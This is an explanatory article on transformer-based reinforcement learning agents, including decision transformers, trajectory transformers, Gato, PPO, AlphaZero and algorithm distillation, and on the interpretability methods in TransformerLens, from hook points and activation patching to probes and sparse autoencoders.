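# Transformer-based reinforcement learning agents and the interpretability tools for tracing their decisions

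## How a transformer can act as a decision-making policy

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and nearly all large language models now use it. Transformers can also choose actions, such as chess moves, key presses in Minecraft, or motor commands for a robot arm. Training them to do this usually draws on reinforcement learning, in which a system improves according to the rewards that follow its actions. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks, and most of its tools were developed for language models. How well those tools work on agents depends partly on how the agent was trained. A network that copied recorded play and one that learned from its own wins and losses can differ considerably inside, even if they share an architecture.

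### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning treats a decision problem as a loop. At each step, the agent receives an *observation* of all or part of the environment's *state* and picks an *action*. The environment then returns a numerical *reward* and moves to a new state. A chess player can see the full state on the board, apart from details such as castling rights and repetitions. An agent in a first-person game sees only the picture on the screen, so it has to remember what is behind it.

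One run from start to finish is an episode, and the record of its observations, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and the return-to-go at a given step is the sum still to come. Many algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, based on what the agent has observed. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average return over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's own choices.

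The *value function* gives, for each state, the average return-to-go a policy would collect from there. An action's *advantage* is the average return-to-go after taking that action, minus the value of the state. If a policy collects 0.3 on average from some state, and 0.5 on average after taking one action there, that action has an advantage of 0.2. Standard methods learn value functions by bootstrapping, which means they adjust the estimate for one state towards the reward plus the estimate for the next state, so information about a reward travels backwards one step at a time.

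Training can be online or offline. In online training, the agent acts, observes the results and updates its policy from that experience. In offline training, it learns only from a fixed set of trajectories recorded by other agents or people, so it cannot try an action to find out what would happen.

### The transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or part of one. In an agent it can be a game state, an action, a patch of a camera image or one square of a chessboard. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. From then on each token position carries one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector at the end is the original embedding plus everything the layers wrote along the way. (A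 rescaling step, layer normalisation, sits between the layers and will cause trouble later.)

Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from some positions to others. At every position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all the others by taking inner products, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

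output at position i = Σⱼ weightᵢⱼ · valueⱼ, where weightᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (queryᵢ · keyⱼ)

In an agent, a head might bring information about an object that appeared ten steps ago to the position where the network picks its next action. Most policies use a causal mask, which sets the attention weights on later positions to zero so that no position can use information from later ones. The second part of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

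A final matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "left", "right" and "forward" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. Many agents also have a value head, a second output that estimates the return-to-go.

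### Decision transformers

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on recorded trajectories with little more than next-token prediction. They labeled each recorded step with the total reward that followed it, trained the network to reproduce the recorded actions given those labels, and gave it a high label when it had to act.

Take an episode of three steps with rewards 2, 0 and 3. The return-to-go at the first step is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5. By the second step the 2 is already in the bank, so 0 + 3 = 3 remains. At the third step it is 3 again. Each step then contributes a return-to-go, a state and an action to the sequence, in that order:

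5, s₁, a₁, 3, s₂, a₂, 3, s₃, a₃

The network's input holds the last K steps as 3K tokens, three per step. Chen and colleagues used K = 30 for most of their Atari games. A separate small layer embeds each of the three token types, but if the state is an image, a convolutional network embeds it instead. The three tokens of a step also receive the same learned vector for the time, whereas in language models every token has its own position.

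At each state token, the network predicts the action that came next in the record. The causal mask lets that position attend to the current step's return-to-go and state and to everything before them, but not to the action being predicted. For discrete actions, the loss is −log of the probability the network assigned to the recorded action, averaged over steps. For continuous actions, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. Rewards enter only as inputs, so no term in the loss favours a high score.

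At run time, the operator must choose the first return-to-go because the future rewards are not yet known. Suppose the operator sets it to 5. If the network's first action earns a reward of 2, the program subtracts that from the target and feeds in 3 for the next step. A reward of 0 then leaves the target at 3, and a final reward of 3 brings it to 0. If the first reward had been 1, the second target would have been 4, and the network would have had to act on a combination of state and target that might be rare in its training data. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), the usual practice is to start above the highest theoretically possible return, although a target that is much too high or too low hurts performance.

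This kind of imitation can outperform its training data. Chen and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest path through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. They trained the network only on random walks. Most random walks are long, but some contain a short route to the goal from some node, and those stretches have a high return-to-go label. When conditioned on the highest return at each node, the network produced optimal paths without any expert demonstrations.

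The decision transformer did well on standard tests for such a simple method. Chen and colleagues report an average score of 74.7 across nine datasets of simulated running and hopping, where 100 is an expert's score. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), then a leading offline method built on value functions, averaged 63.9, and simply imitating the recorded actions averaged 46.4. The decision transformer's clearest advantage over CQL was in a grid world where the agent must pick up a key early on to open a door much later. With 10,000 random trajectories, it succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%, because CQL had to propagate the reward back through many irrelevant steps. On Atari, with 1% of the recorded data, the decision transformer scored well above CQL at Breakout but far below it at Qbert (15.4 against 104.2, where 100 is a professional player's score).

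The decision transformer's performance owes less to the transformer than its name suggests, at least in the running tasks. Chen and colleagues tried copying only the best tenth of the data, without return labels, and scored 56.7 on average on the simulated-control tasks, against the decision transformer's 56.1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes RvS, a method of Emmons and colleagues in which a small MLP takes only the current state and the desired return. It matches the decision transformer on most of the same tasks with a fraction of the parameters. On Atari, however, copying the best tenth scored only 28.5 at Breakout, against the decision transformer's 267.5, and a decision transformer with K = 1 scored 2.5 at Pong, against 106.1 with its normal context. Whether a decision transformer uses its history or reacts only to the present state and the target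 therefore has to be determined separately for each network.

One weakness of the decision transformer is stitching, which means joining the good parts of different trajectories. Suppose the data contains three episodes. The first takes action x from state A, earns 2, reaches state B and then earns nothing. The second takes action y from A and earns 4. The third starts elsewhere, passes through B and earns 3 from there on. The best plan from A is to take x and then follow the third episode, for a total of 5. A value-based method can find this plan because it learns that B is worth 3. In the decision transformer's data, though, action x at A is labelled 2 and action y is labelled 4, so the model chooses y when asked for a high return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats stitching as the method's central limitation and covers variants that try to repair it.

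### Why conditioning on return fails under chance

A second, more fundamental weakness appears when returns depend on chance. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and a safe option that always returns 0.5, five times the gamble's average. In 1,000 recorded episodes where the recording policy chose each option half the time, about 50 of the gambles returned 1, and none of the safe choices did. The decision transformer estimates how likely each action is given the state and the return, and every episode that returned 1 was a gamble. An operator who asks for a return of 1 therefore gets an agent that always gambles and averages 0.1, a third of the recording policy's average of 0.3. Asking for 0.5 would produce the safe choice, but the operator would already have to know that 0.5 is the best achievable average.

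More data does not help, because the estimate is correct. It identifies the action that usually came before a return of 1, but a good policy needs the action with the highest average return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show this in *You Can't Count on Luck* with their own gambling task. One action always gives a return of 1, while another sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Among trajectories with a return of 1, two-thirds took the sure action and one-third took the gamble, so even a perfect model conditioned on a return of 1 averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.17. The trained decision transformer scored −0.02. Paster and colleagues add that the problem is hard to see in the usual benchmarks, because Atari games and simulated running are deterministic or nearly so, and repeating a sequence of actions that once scored well will score well again.

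They also prove that, given unlimited data, a policy can reliably reach the outcome it conditions on if and only if knowing that outcome gives no extra information about how the environment will behave. The gamble violates this condition. It wins one time in ten overall but every time in episodes with a return of 1, so a network conditioned on that return has in effect trained in an environment where the gamble never loses.

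Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return of each trajectory with an average that does not depend on luck. First, a network sorts the trajectories into clusters. It is trained so that a trajectory's cluster helps predict the agent's actions but does not help a second network predict the environment's next state. The clusters can therefore carry information about what the agent did but not about how lucky it was. ESPER then computes the average return of each cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on those averages. In the example above, the gambles would form one cluster with an average of 0.1 and the safe choices another with an average of 0.5. No trajectory would be labeled 1 any longer, and conditioning on the highest label, 0.5, would lead the policy to the safe choice.

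On three games of chance, each with a best possible average of 1.0, Paster and colleagues report these scores:

| Task | Conditioning on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The drawback is that this method needs an adversarial training stage, in which two networks have opposing objectives, and brings back something close to a value function, which the decision transformer was meant to do without.

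*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies methods that collect trajectories, keep the successful ones and imitate them. It proves that such a method never makes the policy worse if the definition of success matches the real objective. The method then makes the largest improvement possible within a limit, determined by the data, on how much the policy may change. One way to make the definition match is to rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and label each trajectory a success with probability equal to its rescaled return.

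Applied to the gamble, the trick labels about 50 gambles and 250 safe choices as successes. A policy that imitates those successes picks the safe option five times out of six and earns 0.43 on average, up from 0.30 but short of the 0.50 that always playing safe would earn. Russo proves that the relative gain always equals the square of the spread in the options' average payoffs divided by their mean, which here is (0.2 / 0.3)² = 0.44, or 44%. The same identity explains the method's other failure, excessive caution. When two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, imitating successes closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing the better one.

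Demanding a high return then distorts the definition of success. This can sharpen the signal, and in Russo's simulation with 100 options, fairly high thresholds outperformed the faithful labels. Beyond some point, however, the threshold selected volatile options with poor average returns, and the policy performed worse than the one that generated the data.

### Predicting and searching whole trajectories

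*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduced the trajectory transformer at the same time as the decision transformer was published. The trajectory transformer predicts states, actions and rewards, then uses those predictions to plan. It assigns every number in the record to a bin and represents each one as a token. A simulated runner with 17 state readings and 6 motor commands therefore needs 24 tokens per step, including one for the reward, while a decision transformer needs three. The loss covers all 24 tokens, so the network learns how the environment responds as well as what the recorded policy did.

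A trajectory transformer agent chooses actions using beam search, a procedure from machine translation that extends several candidate sequences in parallel and keeps only the best few at each stage. Ordinary beam search keeps the most probable sequences, which makes the agent imitate the behaviour in its training data. To make the agent seek reward, Janner and colleagues use the network to propose likely transitions, then keep the candidates with the highest sum of predicted rewards so far and predicted return-to-go. The agent takes the first action of the best candidate, observes the result and searches again.

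Staying close to likely transitions guards against a common failure of planning with a learned model, where the search finds action sequences whose high predicted rewards come from the model's errors. It protects less well against luck, because the filter can keep a sequence with a fortunate predicted transition as easily as one with a good action. The method is also slow, since every decision requires generating many long sequences. Part of the decision is easier to interpret, however, because the planning happens outside the network in a search program that anyone can read, while the transformer supplies the predictions.

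### Behavioural cloning at scale

Behavioural cloning trains the network to predict the recorded action from the history, without using returns. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters trained this way on 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, block stacking with a real robot arm, image captioning and conversation.

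Gato converts all its data into one stream of tokens. Text becomes word pieces numbered up to 32,000, images become patches of 16 × 16 pixels, and button presses become small integers. Gato scales continuous values, such as joint torques, to the range from −1 to 1 and sorts them into 1,024 bins. Each time step contains the observation tokens, then a separator, then the action tokens. The training loss counts only text and actions, so Gato is not trained to predict what it will see next. At run time, it produces an action one token at a time, the environment returns an observation, and the program appends that observation to the context, which holds 1,024 tokens.

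The same simulated body can be used for several tasks, so the network needs some indication of which task to perform. Reed and colleagues prepended part of another episode of the same task to a quarter of the training sequences, and at test time they prompted the network with a successful demonstration. It reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, but mostly scored below the specialist agents that produced its training data. Only those agents were trained with reinforcement learning, and their episodes were filtered to keep those that reached at least 80% of the expert score.

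Cloning has two known limits. Small mistakes compound, because one wrong action can lead to a situation that no demonstrator encountered, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too. The cloned policy can also do no better than the demonstrations it learned from.

### Cloning followed by reinforcement learning

An agent can learn by cloning first and then by practising. Cloning gets it past early training, when an agent that acts at random would almost never earn a reward to learn from. The standard early example is VPT, a Minecraft agent that copied 70,000 hours of human play from video but still needed a stage of reinforcement learning to craft diamond tools. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) credits that stage with the largest gains.

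Robots can be trained the same way, with an added idea similar to the decision transformer's. In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence start from a large model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes take over to correct it. A second network learns a value function from all the results. The program uses this function to estimate each recorded action's advantage and tags the action as better than usual or not. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the tag as an extra input, and at run time the tag is always set to "better". They report that this method, RECAP, more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso.

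The tag handles chance better than a raw return does, though not perfectly. In the gamble example, the value of the choice is 0.3. A winning gamble beats that and gets the tag, but so does every safe choice. Of the 550 tagged episodes, 500 are safe, so the conditioned policy plays safe 91% of the time. It still gambles the rest of the time because the tag depends on the outcome that followed each action, including lucky wins.

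Amin and colleagues chose conditioning over the more common policy gradients because policy gradients need the probability of an action. Their model generates continuous movements by a process called flow matching, which makes that probability hard to compute.

### Training from scratch with policy gradients

A policy gradient method runs the policy, evaluates the results, and changes the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. This is closely related to imitation. Russo shows that, for tasks that either succeed or fail, training a policy to imitate its own successful attempts, with new attempts collected after every update, changes the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE, the oldest policy gradient algorithm, though the step size may differ.

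The standard method is PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Fresh experience is expensive, so one would like to make several updates from each batch of it, but then the policy drifts away from the one that collected the data and the estimated advantages stop being reliable. PPO compares the new probability of each action with the old one, takes the ratio r, and maximises the average of

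min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the estimated advantage and clip holds the ratio within the stated range. Say ε is 0.2 and an action with an advantage of 1 had a probability of 0.25. Raising the probability to 0.30 makes r = 1.2 and increases the objective. Raising it further to 0.40 gains nothing, because the clipped term stays at 1.2, so the update has no reason to go there. If the advantage were −1 and the probability had risen to 0.40 by mistake, the minimum would pick the unclipped −1.6, and the full penalty would remain to pull the probability back. A value network, trained alongside, supplies the advantages.

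Ordinary transformers long worked badly in online reinforcement learning. Parisotto, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning*, found that a standard transformer often did no better than a random policy, even with the warm-up schedules and careful initial weights that make training work for text. Part of the reason is that the policy gathers its own data, so a bad update also spoils the next batch, whereas in supervised learning the next batch corrects the error.

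The original transformer applies layer normalisation to the residual stream, so every layer distorts the observation before it reaches the output. Parisotto and colleagues moved the normalisation to the input of each attention and MLP block. These blocks output values near zero at the start of training, so the current observation passes almost unchanged to the policy, and the agent can learn to react to it before learning to use memory. They also replaced the additions to the residual stream with learned gates, which start out almost closed. The resulting network, GTrXL, clearly beat an LSTM (the older recurrent network that most agents then used for memory) on a suite of 30 simulated 3D tasks, with most of the gain on tasks that need memory. However, a gated stream is no longer a plain sum of the layers' outputs, which makes it harder to split the network's output into contributions from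 each layer.

Transformers remain difficult to train with online reinforcement learning. Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, call them underexplored in this setting and trace one source of instability to the common practice of sharing a transformer between the policy and the value network. The two networks' training signals conflict, and in one set-up the gradients grew until training collapsed. Blocking the value network's signal from the shared transformer fixed this, as did using two separate transformers, which takes more computation. They also found that agents trained only on full-length windows performed badly in the opening steps of an episode, because they had never been trained to choose actions there. Training on windows that cross the boundary between two episodes fixed this.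 With such changes, transformers became competitive on simulated robot tasks.

### Self-play with tree search

In board games, a program can also get a training signal by looking ahead with the exact rules. AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), started from random play, given only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours.

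Its network has a policy head, which gives a probability for each move, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, exploring first the moves to which the policy head gives high probability. It evaluates each new position with the value head and passes the result back up the tree, so that promising moves get more visits. The policy head is then trained to match the share of visits each move received. If the search makes 100 visits from the current position, 70 through one move, 20 through a second and 10 through a third, the training targets for those moves are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The value head is trained to predict how the game ended. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and produces better training targets.

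AlphaZero used a convolutional network, but its open-source successor, Leela Chess Zero, now uses a transformer. The version that interpretability researchers have studied has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board rather than steps in time, so the network needs no causal mask. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, in which the policy head scores every pairing of a starting square with a destination square. The network is trained to reproduce the result of a search in one pass, without searching itself, so there is pressure to develop some look-ahead of its own.

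### Learning to learn within the context

The policies above have fixed weights once training ends, and few of them get better at a new task by trying it. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) suspected that the training data was the cause, because recordings of finished experts contain no learning to imitate. For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, they ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch on many separate tasks and saved each complete history, from the first poor episodes to the last good ones. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of history long enough to span several episodes. Because the recorded agent kept improving, the transformer had to pick actions slightly better than those already in the context to predict accurately.

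In the Dark Room test, the agent stands in a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal and is rewarded only for reaching it, so on a new task the observation doesn't reveal where the goal is. The distilled transformer explores, finds the goal and returns to it in later episodes without any change to its weights. The control was a network with the same architecture and loss, trained only on expert trajectories. On a related bandit task, it did poorly while the distilled network learned well. The distilled networks also needed less experience on a new task than the algorithm that produced their training data.

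Context length is the main limitation, since several episodes have to fit into the input and the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length.

### The routes in use in 2026

Cloning followed by reinforcement learning is the main way to train large systems. In robotics, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pools the experience of 96 robots, and both its own method and the RECAP version it compares against start from a policy trained on demonstrations and corrections. The RECAP version tags the top 30% of recorded moments as good, and its use as a comparison shows that conditioning on a learned advantage has become a baseline. Language models are also trained first to imitate text and then with reinforcement learning. PPO remains a reference point for that second stage, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) is one attempt to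 replace its clipping rule. Imitating filtered successes is also routine in training language models, and Russo's concern about luck mostly doesn't apply there because adding a token to a text has no random outcome.

Self-play with search still produces the strongest game-playing agents. Monroe and colleagues report that their transformer added more than 100 Elo points to the chess engine Leela and led to tournament victories over Stockfish, the usual champion. A major release of a chess engine rarely gains more than 50 points.

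The decision transformer is now more a research topic than a production method. *DT-JEPA* (2026) lists variants that condition on a sample trajectory, future states or a learned task description instead of a return, and adds another. Algorithm distillation is also mainly a research topic. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) addresses the still-open problem of long contexts, and the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) emphasizes the choice of training histories. It argues that if tasks can change midway, the histories should keep the moments that show that old experience no longer applies, even when those moments score badly. Outside simulation, training a transformer policy online from scratch remains the least common approach, and *Accelerating Transformers in Online RL* (2025) gives the usual reason,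 that it tends to be less stable in practice than starting from recorded data.

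## EasyTransformer and TransformerLens: reading and changing a network's activations

To find out why a policy turned left, a researcher needs the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between the observation and the final logits. Unlike weights, which stay fixed after training, activations differ for every input, and ordinary machine-learning software discards most of them as soon as the next layer has used them. TransformerLens is a Python library that saves activations under readable names and lets the user replace any of them while the network runs. It was first made for language models, but it can also run a policy built from the same layers.

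Neel Nanda wrote the library in 2022, after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. In his package description for TransformerLens, he recalls that independent researchers had good free software for training and running models but very little for examining their insides. He modelled the library on Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic. He mainly wanted to shorten the time between thinking of an experiment and seeing the result. He also pointed out that many open problems need only a small model and a free online notebook.

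Nanda first called the library EasyTransformer and probably renamed it TransformerLens between late August 2022 and late January 2023. The index Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 26 August 2022, and a tutorial by the researcher who posts as StefanHex, last revised on 27 January 2023, uses the new name, with the old one in brackets. The change broke some existing code, so Nanda kept the old version available.

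### Hook points, the cache and edits

The original library had its own transformer implementation, a class called HookedTransformer, into which it copied the published weights of models such as GPT-2. Many slightly different models shared this implementation, so analysis code written for one would run on another once the model name was changed. Nanda acknowledged that this made the source code hard to read.

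At each internal step the implementation passes the current activation through a hook point, which normally returns it unchanged. If the user has attached a function to that hook point, the program calls the function with the activation and passes the result to the next step. Each hook point's name gives its layer and its place in the layer. The table lists some hook points in the first layer of GPT-2 small, with the array size at each for a 10-token text. The model has 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token, and each head works with vectors of 64 numbers. Version 3 of the library renamed many hook points, as *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes, but the old names still work.

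| Activation | Old name | Name in version 3 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer | `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.0.hook_in` | 10 × 768 |
| Queries | `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.0.attn.q.hook_out` | 10 × 12 × 64 |
| Attention weights | `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | unchanged | 12 × 10 × 10 |
| Output of all heads together | `blocks.0.hook_attn_out` | `blocks.0.attn.hook_out` | 10 × 768 |
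| Output of the MLP | `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out` | `blocks.0.mlp.hook_out` | 10 × 768 |
| Residual stream leaving the layer | `blocks.0.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.0.hook_out` | 10 × 768 |

Two calls do most of the work. `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns its logits together with a dictionary of activations, and `run_with_hooks` runs it with the user's functions attached and removes them afterwards. This fragment records a normal run and then repeats it with the fourth head of the first layer switched off (the numbering starts at 0):

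```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(tokens)

def switch_off_head_3(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 3, :] = 0
    return z

new_logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.0.attn.hook_z", switch_off_head_3)])
```

Here `z` is each head's weighted average of values, before a final matrix turns it into the head's addition to the residual stream. Comparing `new_logits` with `logits` shows the head's effect on the output for this input. Most of the methods below combine these two calls with a little linear algebra.

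### Logit attribution

The final residual stream at a token position is a sum of contributions: one from the embedding, one from each attention head, one from each MLP, and some constant bias terms. The last matrix of the network holds one vector u for each possible action, and an action's logit is the inner product of u with the normalised stream. Logit attribution splits that inner product up. The usual target is a difference, such as the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right":

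contribution of component c = (r_c / σ) · (u_left − u_right)

Here r_c is the vector that component c added to the stream, and σ is the number the last layer normalisation divides the stream by. Suppose the embedding contributes 0.1, one head 1.6, another head −0.4 and the MLP 0.7. These sum to 2.0, so the policy is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to go left as right, and most of the 2.0 comes from the first head.

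Layer normalisation complicates the sum. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by the spread of its entries, σ, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The older class rewrote a model's weights on loading to remove what it could of this. It folded the learned weights into the next matrix and centred the matrices that write to the stream, which makes subtracting the mean unnecessary. It also centred the last matrix, which shifts all the logits equally and so does not change the probabilities. The division by σ remains, and σ depends on the whole stream. Analysts keep σ at its value from the recorded run, so the split is exact for that run. It does not predict what would happen if they removed a component, because σ would also change.

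Attribution also measures only what a component adds directly to the output. A head in layer 1 can strongly affect the output by determining where a head in layer 3 attends, and still score near zero.

### Ablation

An ablation removes a component's output and measures the change in the network's behaviour, so it does include effects that travel through later layers. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs, so that the component no longer carries information about the present one. In both cases the result is a difference:

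effect = score with the component ablated − score in the normal run

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 5 in the same direction on every input, with small variations around it, and later layers have come to depend on that constant vector. Zero ablation removes it and may wreck the policy, even though the head's output barely depends on the input. Mean ablation keeps the constant vector and removes only the variations. In a decision transformer, the average should also come from tokens of the same type, because averaging return, state and action tokens together gives a vector that never occurs in the network. StefanHex rarely uses either kind, arguing that ablation can damage a model and give strange results. Even an ablation that does no harm doesn't show that the head is unused, because another head may do the same job.

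### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run of the same network, so the inserted vector is always one the network has produced. It takes three runs. For example, a key might lie to the agent's left in the clean run and to its right in the corrupted run, with everything else the same. The third run uses the corrupted input, but a hook overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. If the agent's behaviour moves back towards its behaviour in the clean run, that activation carries information about which side the key is on, and the rest of the network uses it.

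To compare components, researchers rescale the result:

score = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)

Suppose the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right" is 2.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.0 in the patched run. The score is (1.0 + 2.0) / (2.0 + 2.0) = 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three-quarters of the difference. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Scores can fall outside that range, and the scores of different components need not add up to 1. If the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ, the denominator is close to zero and the score is unreliable.

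Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, can give a different result. Suppose only the clean input contains a key. Two heads detect it, and a signal from either is enough to make the agent fetch it. Copying one head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the behaviour, but copying its corrupted output into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still signals. If the agent needs both signals, the results reverse. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss a head that matters.

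StefanHex's tutorial uses patching to find which parts of a network predict a surname. The text "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex" leads GPT-2 to predict "Hart", and the corrupted text has "Carroll" in place of "Hart". Overwriting the residual stream at the surname's position, halfway through the network, with its value from the corrupted text makes the model prefer "Carroll" and drops "Hart" to rank 1,920. Repeating this at every layer and position shows that the surname information stays at its own position until about layer 10, then moves to the last token. Because this behaviour is spread over many layers, StefanHex turned to a two-layer model and patched its heads one at a time. Head 1.6, in the second layer, did most of the copying of the surname to the end of the text, while head 0.2, in the first layer, marked the surname's position with information about the first name before it.

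The two texts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions match. This is easier to arrange in a decision transformer, where every step takes three tokens. StefanHex calls the difference between "Hart" and "Carroll" a somewhat unprincipled score, because "Carroll" may play no part in the original prediction, and suggests averaging over symmetrical pairs or using the probability of the right answer. TransformerLens version 1.1.0 added ready-made functions for patching, according to the release notes reproduced on Safety's *Transformer-lens* page.

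### The two matrices of an attention head

An attention head's weights can reveal what it does without any input. A head turns the residual stream vectors x into queries, keys and values with matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V, and a fourth matrix, W_O, turns the weighted average of values into the vector it writes. Writing x as a row of numbers, the score of position j as seen from position i is

scoreᵢⱼ = xᵢ · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · xⱼᵀ / √d

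where d is the length of the query vector. What position j contributes, before that weighting, is xⱼ · W_V · W_O. The four matrices thus act only in two pairs. The QK matrix, W_Q · W_Kᵀ, determines where the head looks. The OV matrix, W_V · W_O, determines what it writes once it has looked there. In GPT-2 small both are 768 × 768, but because everything passes through 64 numbers, each can act on at most 64 independent directions.

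Researchers make QK readable by multiplying it by the embedding on both sides, which gives a table of how strongly each type of token attends to each other type. They multiply OV by the embedding on one side and the final matrix on the other, which gives a table of how each token, once attended to, changes each output logit. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each table would have over 2.5 billion entries. A grid-world agent with 20 possible objects and 7 actions has an output table of 140 entries, which fits on a page. The tables are exact only in the first layer, because later layers read vectors that earlier layers have changed.

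The matrices also show whether two heads are connected, for example whether head B uses what head A writes as a key. The strength of that link is the size (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the product of B's QK matrix and the transpose of A's OV matrix, divided by the size of each matrix. Unrelated matrices also score above zero, so the score needs a baseline. TransformerLens computes it for all pairs of heads. StefanHex named it as the next test for the two-layer circuit, to see whether head 1.6 takes its keys from what head 0.2 writes.

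### The logit lens

A residual stream has the same length after every layer, so the network's last step can be applied early. The logit lens takes the stream after layer l, normalises it as if it were final, and multiplies it by the last matrix:

logits after layer l = W_U · LN(rₗ)

In an agent, this gives the action the policy would choose if the remaining layers did nothing. A move that appears in layer 3 and remains the top choice through the last layer suggests an early decision, and a late reversal points to the layers that changed the choice. The method assumes that the middle layers represent actions in the same directions as the last layer, which is often false. An early layer that gives unreadable results may therefore still hold plenty of information in another form.

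Two variants try to correct for that. The tuned lens, from Nora Belrose and colleagues, trains a matrix and a constant vector for each layer to translate its stream into the form used at the last layer. This trained translator may learn to make predictions that the network had not yet made at the earlier layer. In 2026 TransformerLens added a Jacobian lens, which computes how small changes at one layer alter a later one, averages those derivatives over many texts, and uses the resulting matrix to translate the earlier layer's vector into the later layer's form.

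### Probes

A probe tests for a fact that the researcher names in advance, such as whether a key is to the agent's left. The researcher records activations x in many game states, labels each state, and fits a small classifier. The commonest kind is linear:

probability that the key is on the left = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training adjusts the vector w and the number b to minimise the average negative log probability assigned to the correct label. The researcher then measures accuracy on states from episodes not used in training. Neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical, so splitting them between training and test data would inflate the accuracy.

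High accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract. It doesn't show that the policy uses the information, or even that the network computed it, because it may be just as easy to extract from the observation. For comparison, researchers can fit the same probe to the raw observation and to an untrained network. To test whether the policy uses the information, they add a multiple of w to the activation during a run, which is called steering, and check whether the agent starts to act as though the key had moved.

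### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features that nobody has named in advance. The idea behind it is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each one a direction in its activations, with only a few active at once. The autoencoder is a separate network, trained on recorded activations, with two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

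The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The list f holds the strengths of the features, and it is much longer than x: for an activation of 768 numbers it might have 24,576 entries. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the active features. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the total strength of the features, so the autoencoder uses few of them. Researchers then look at the situations in which each feature is strongest and try to name it.

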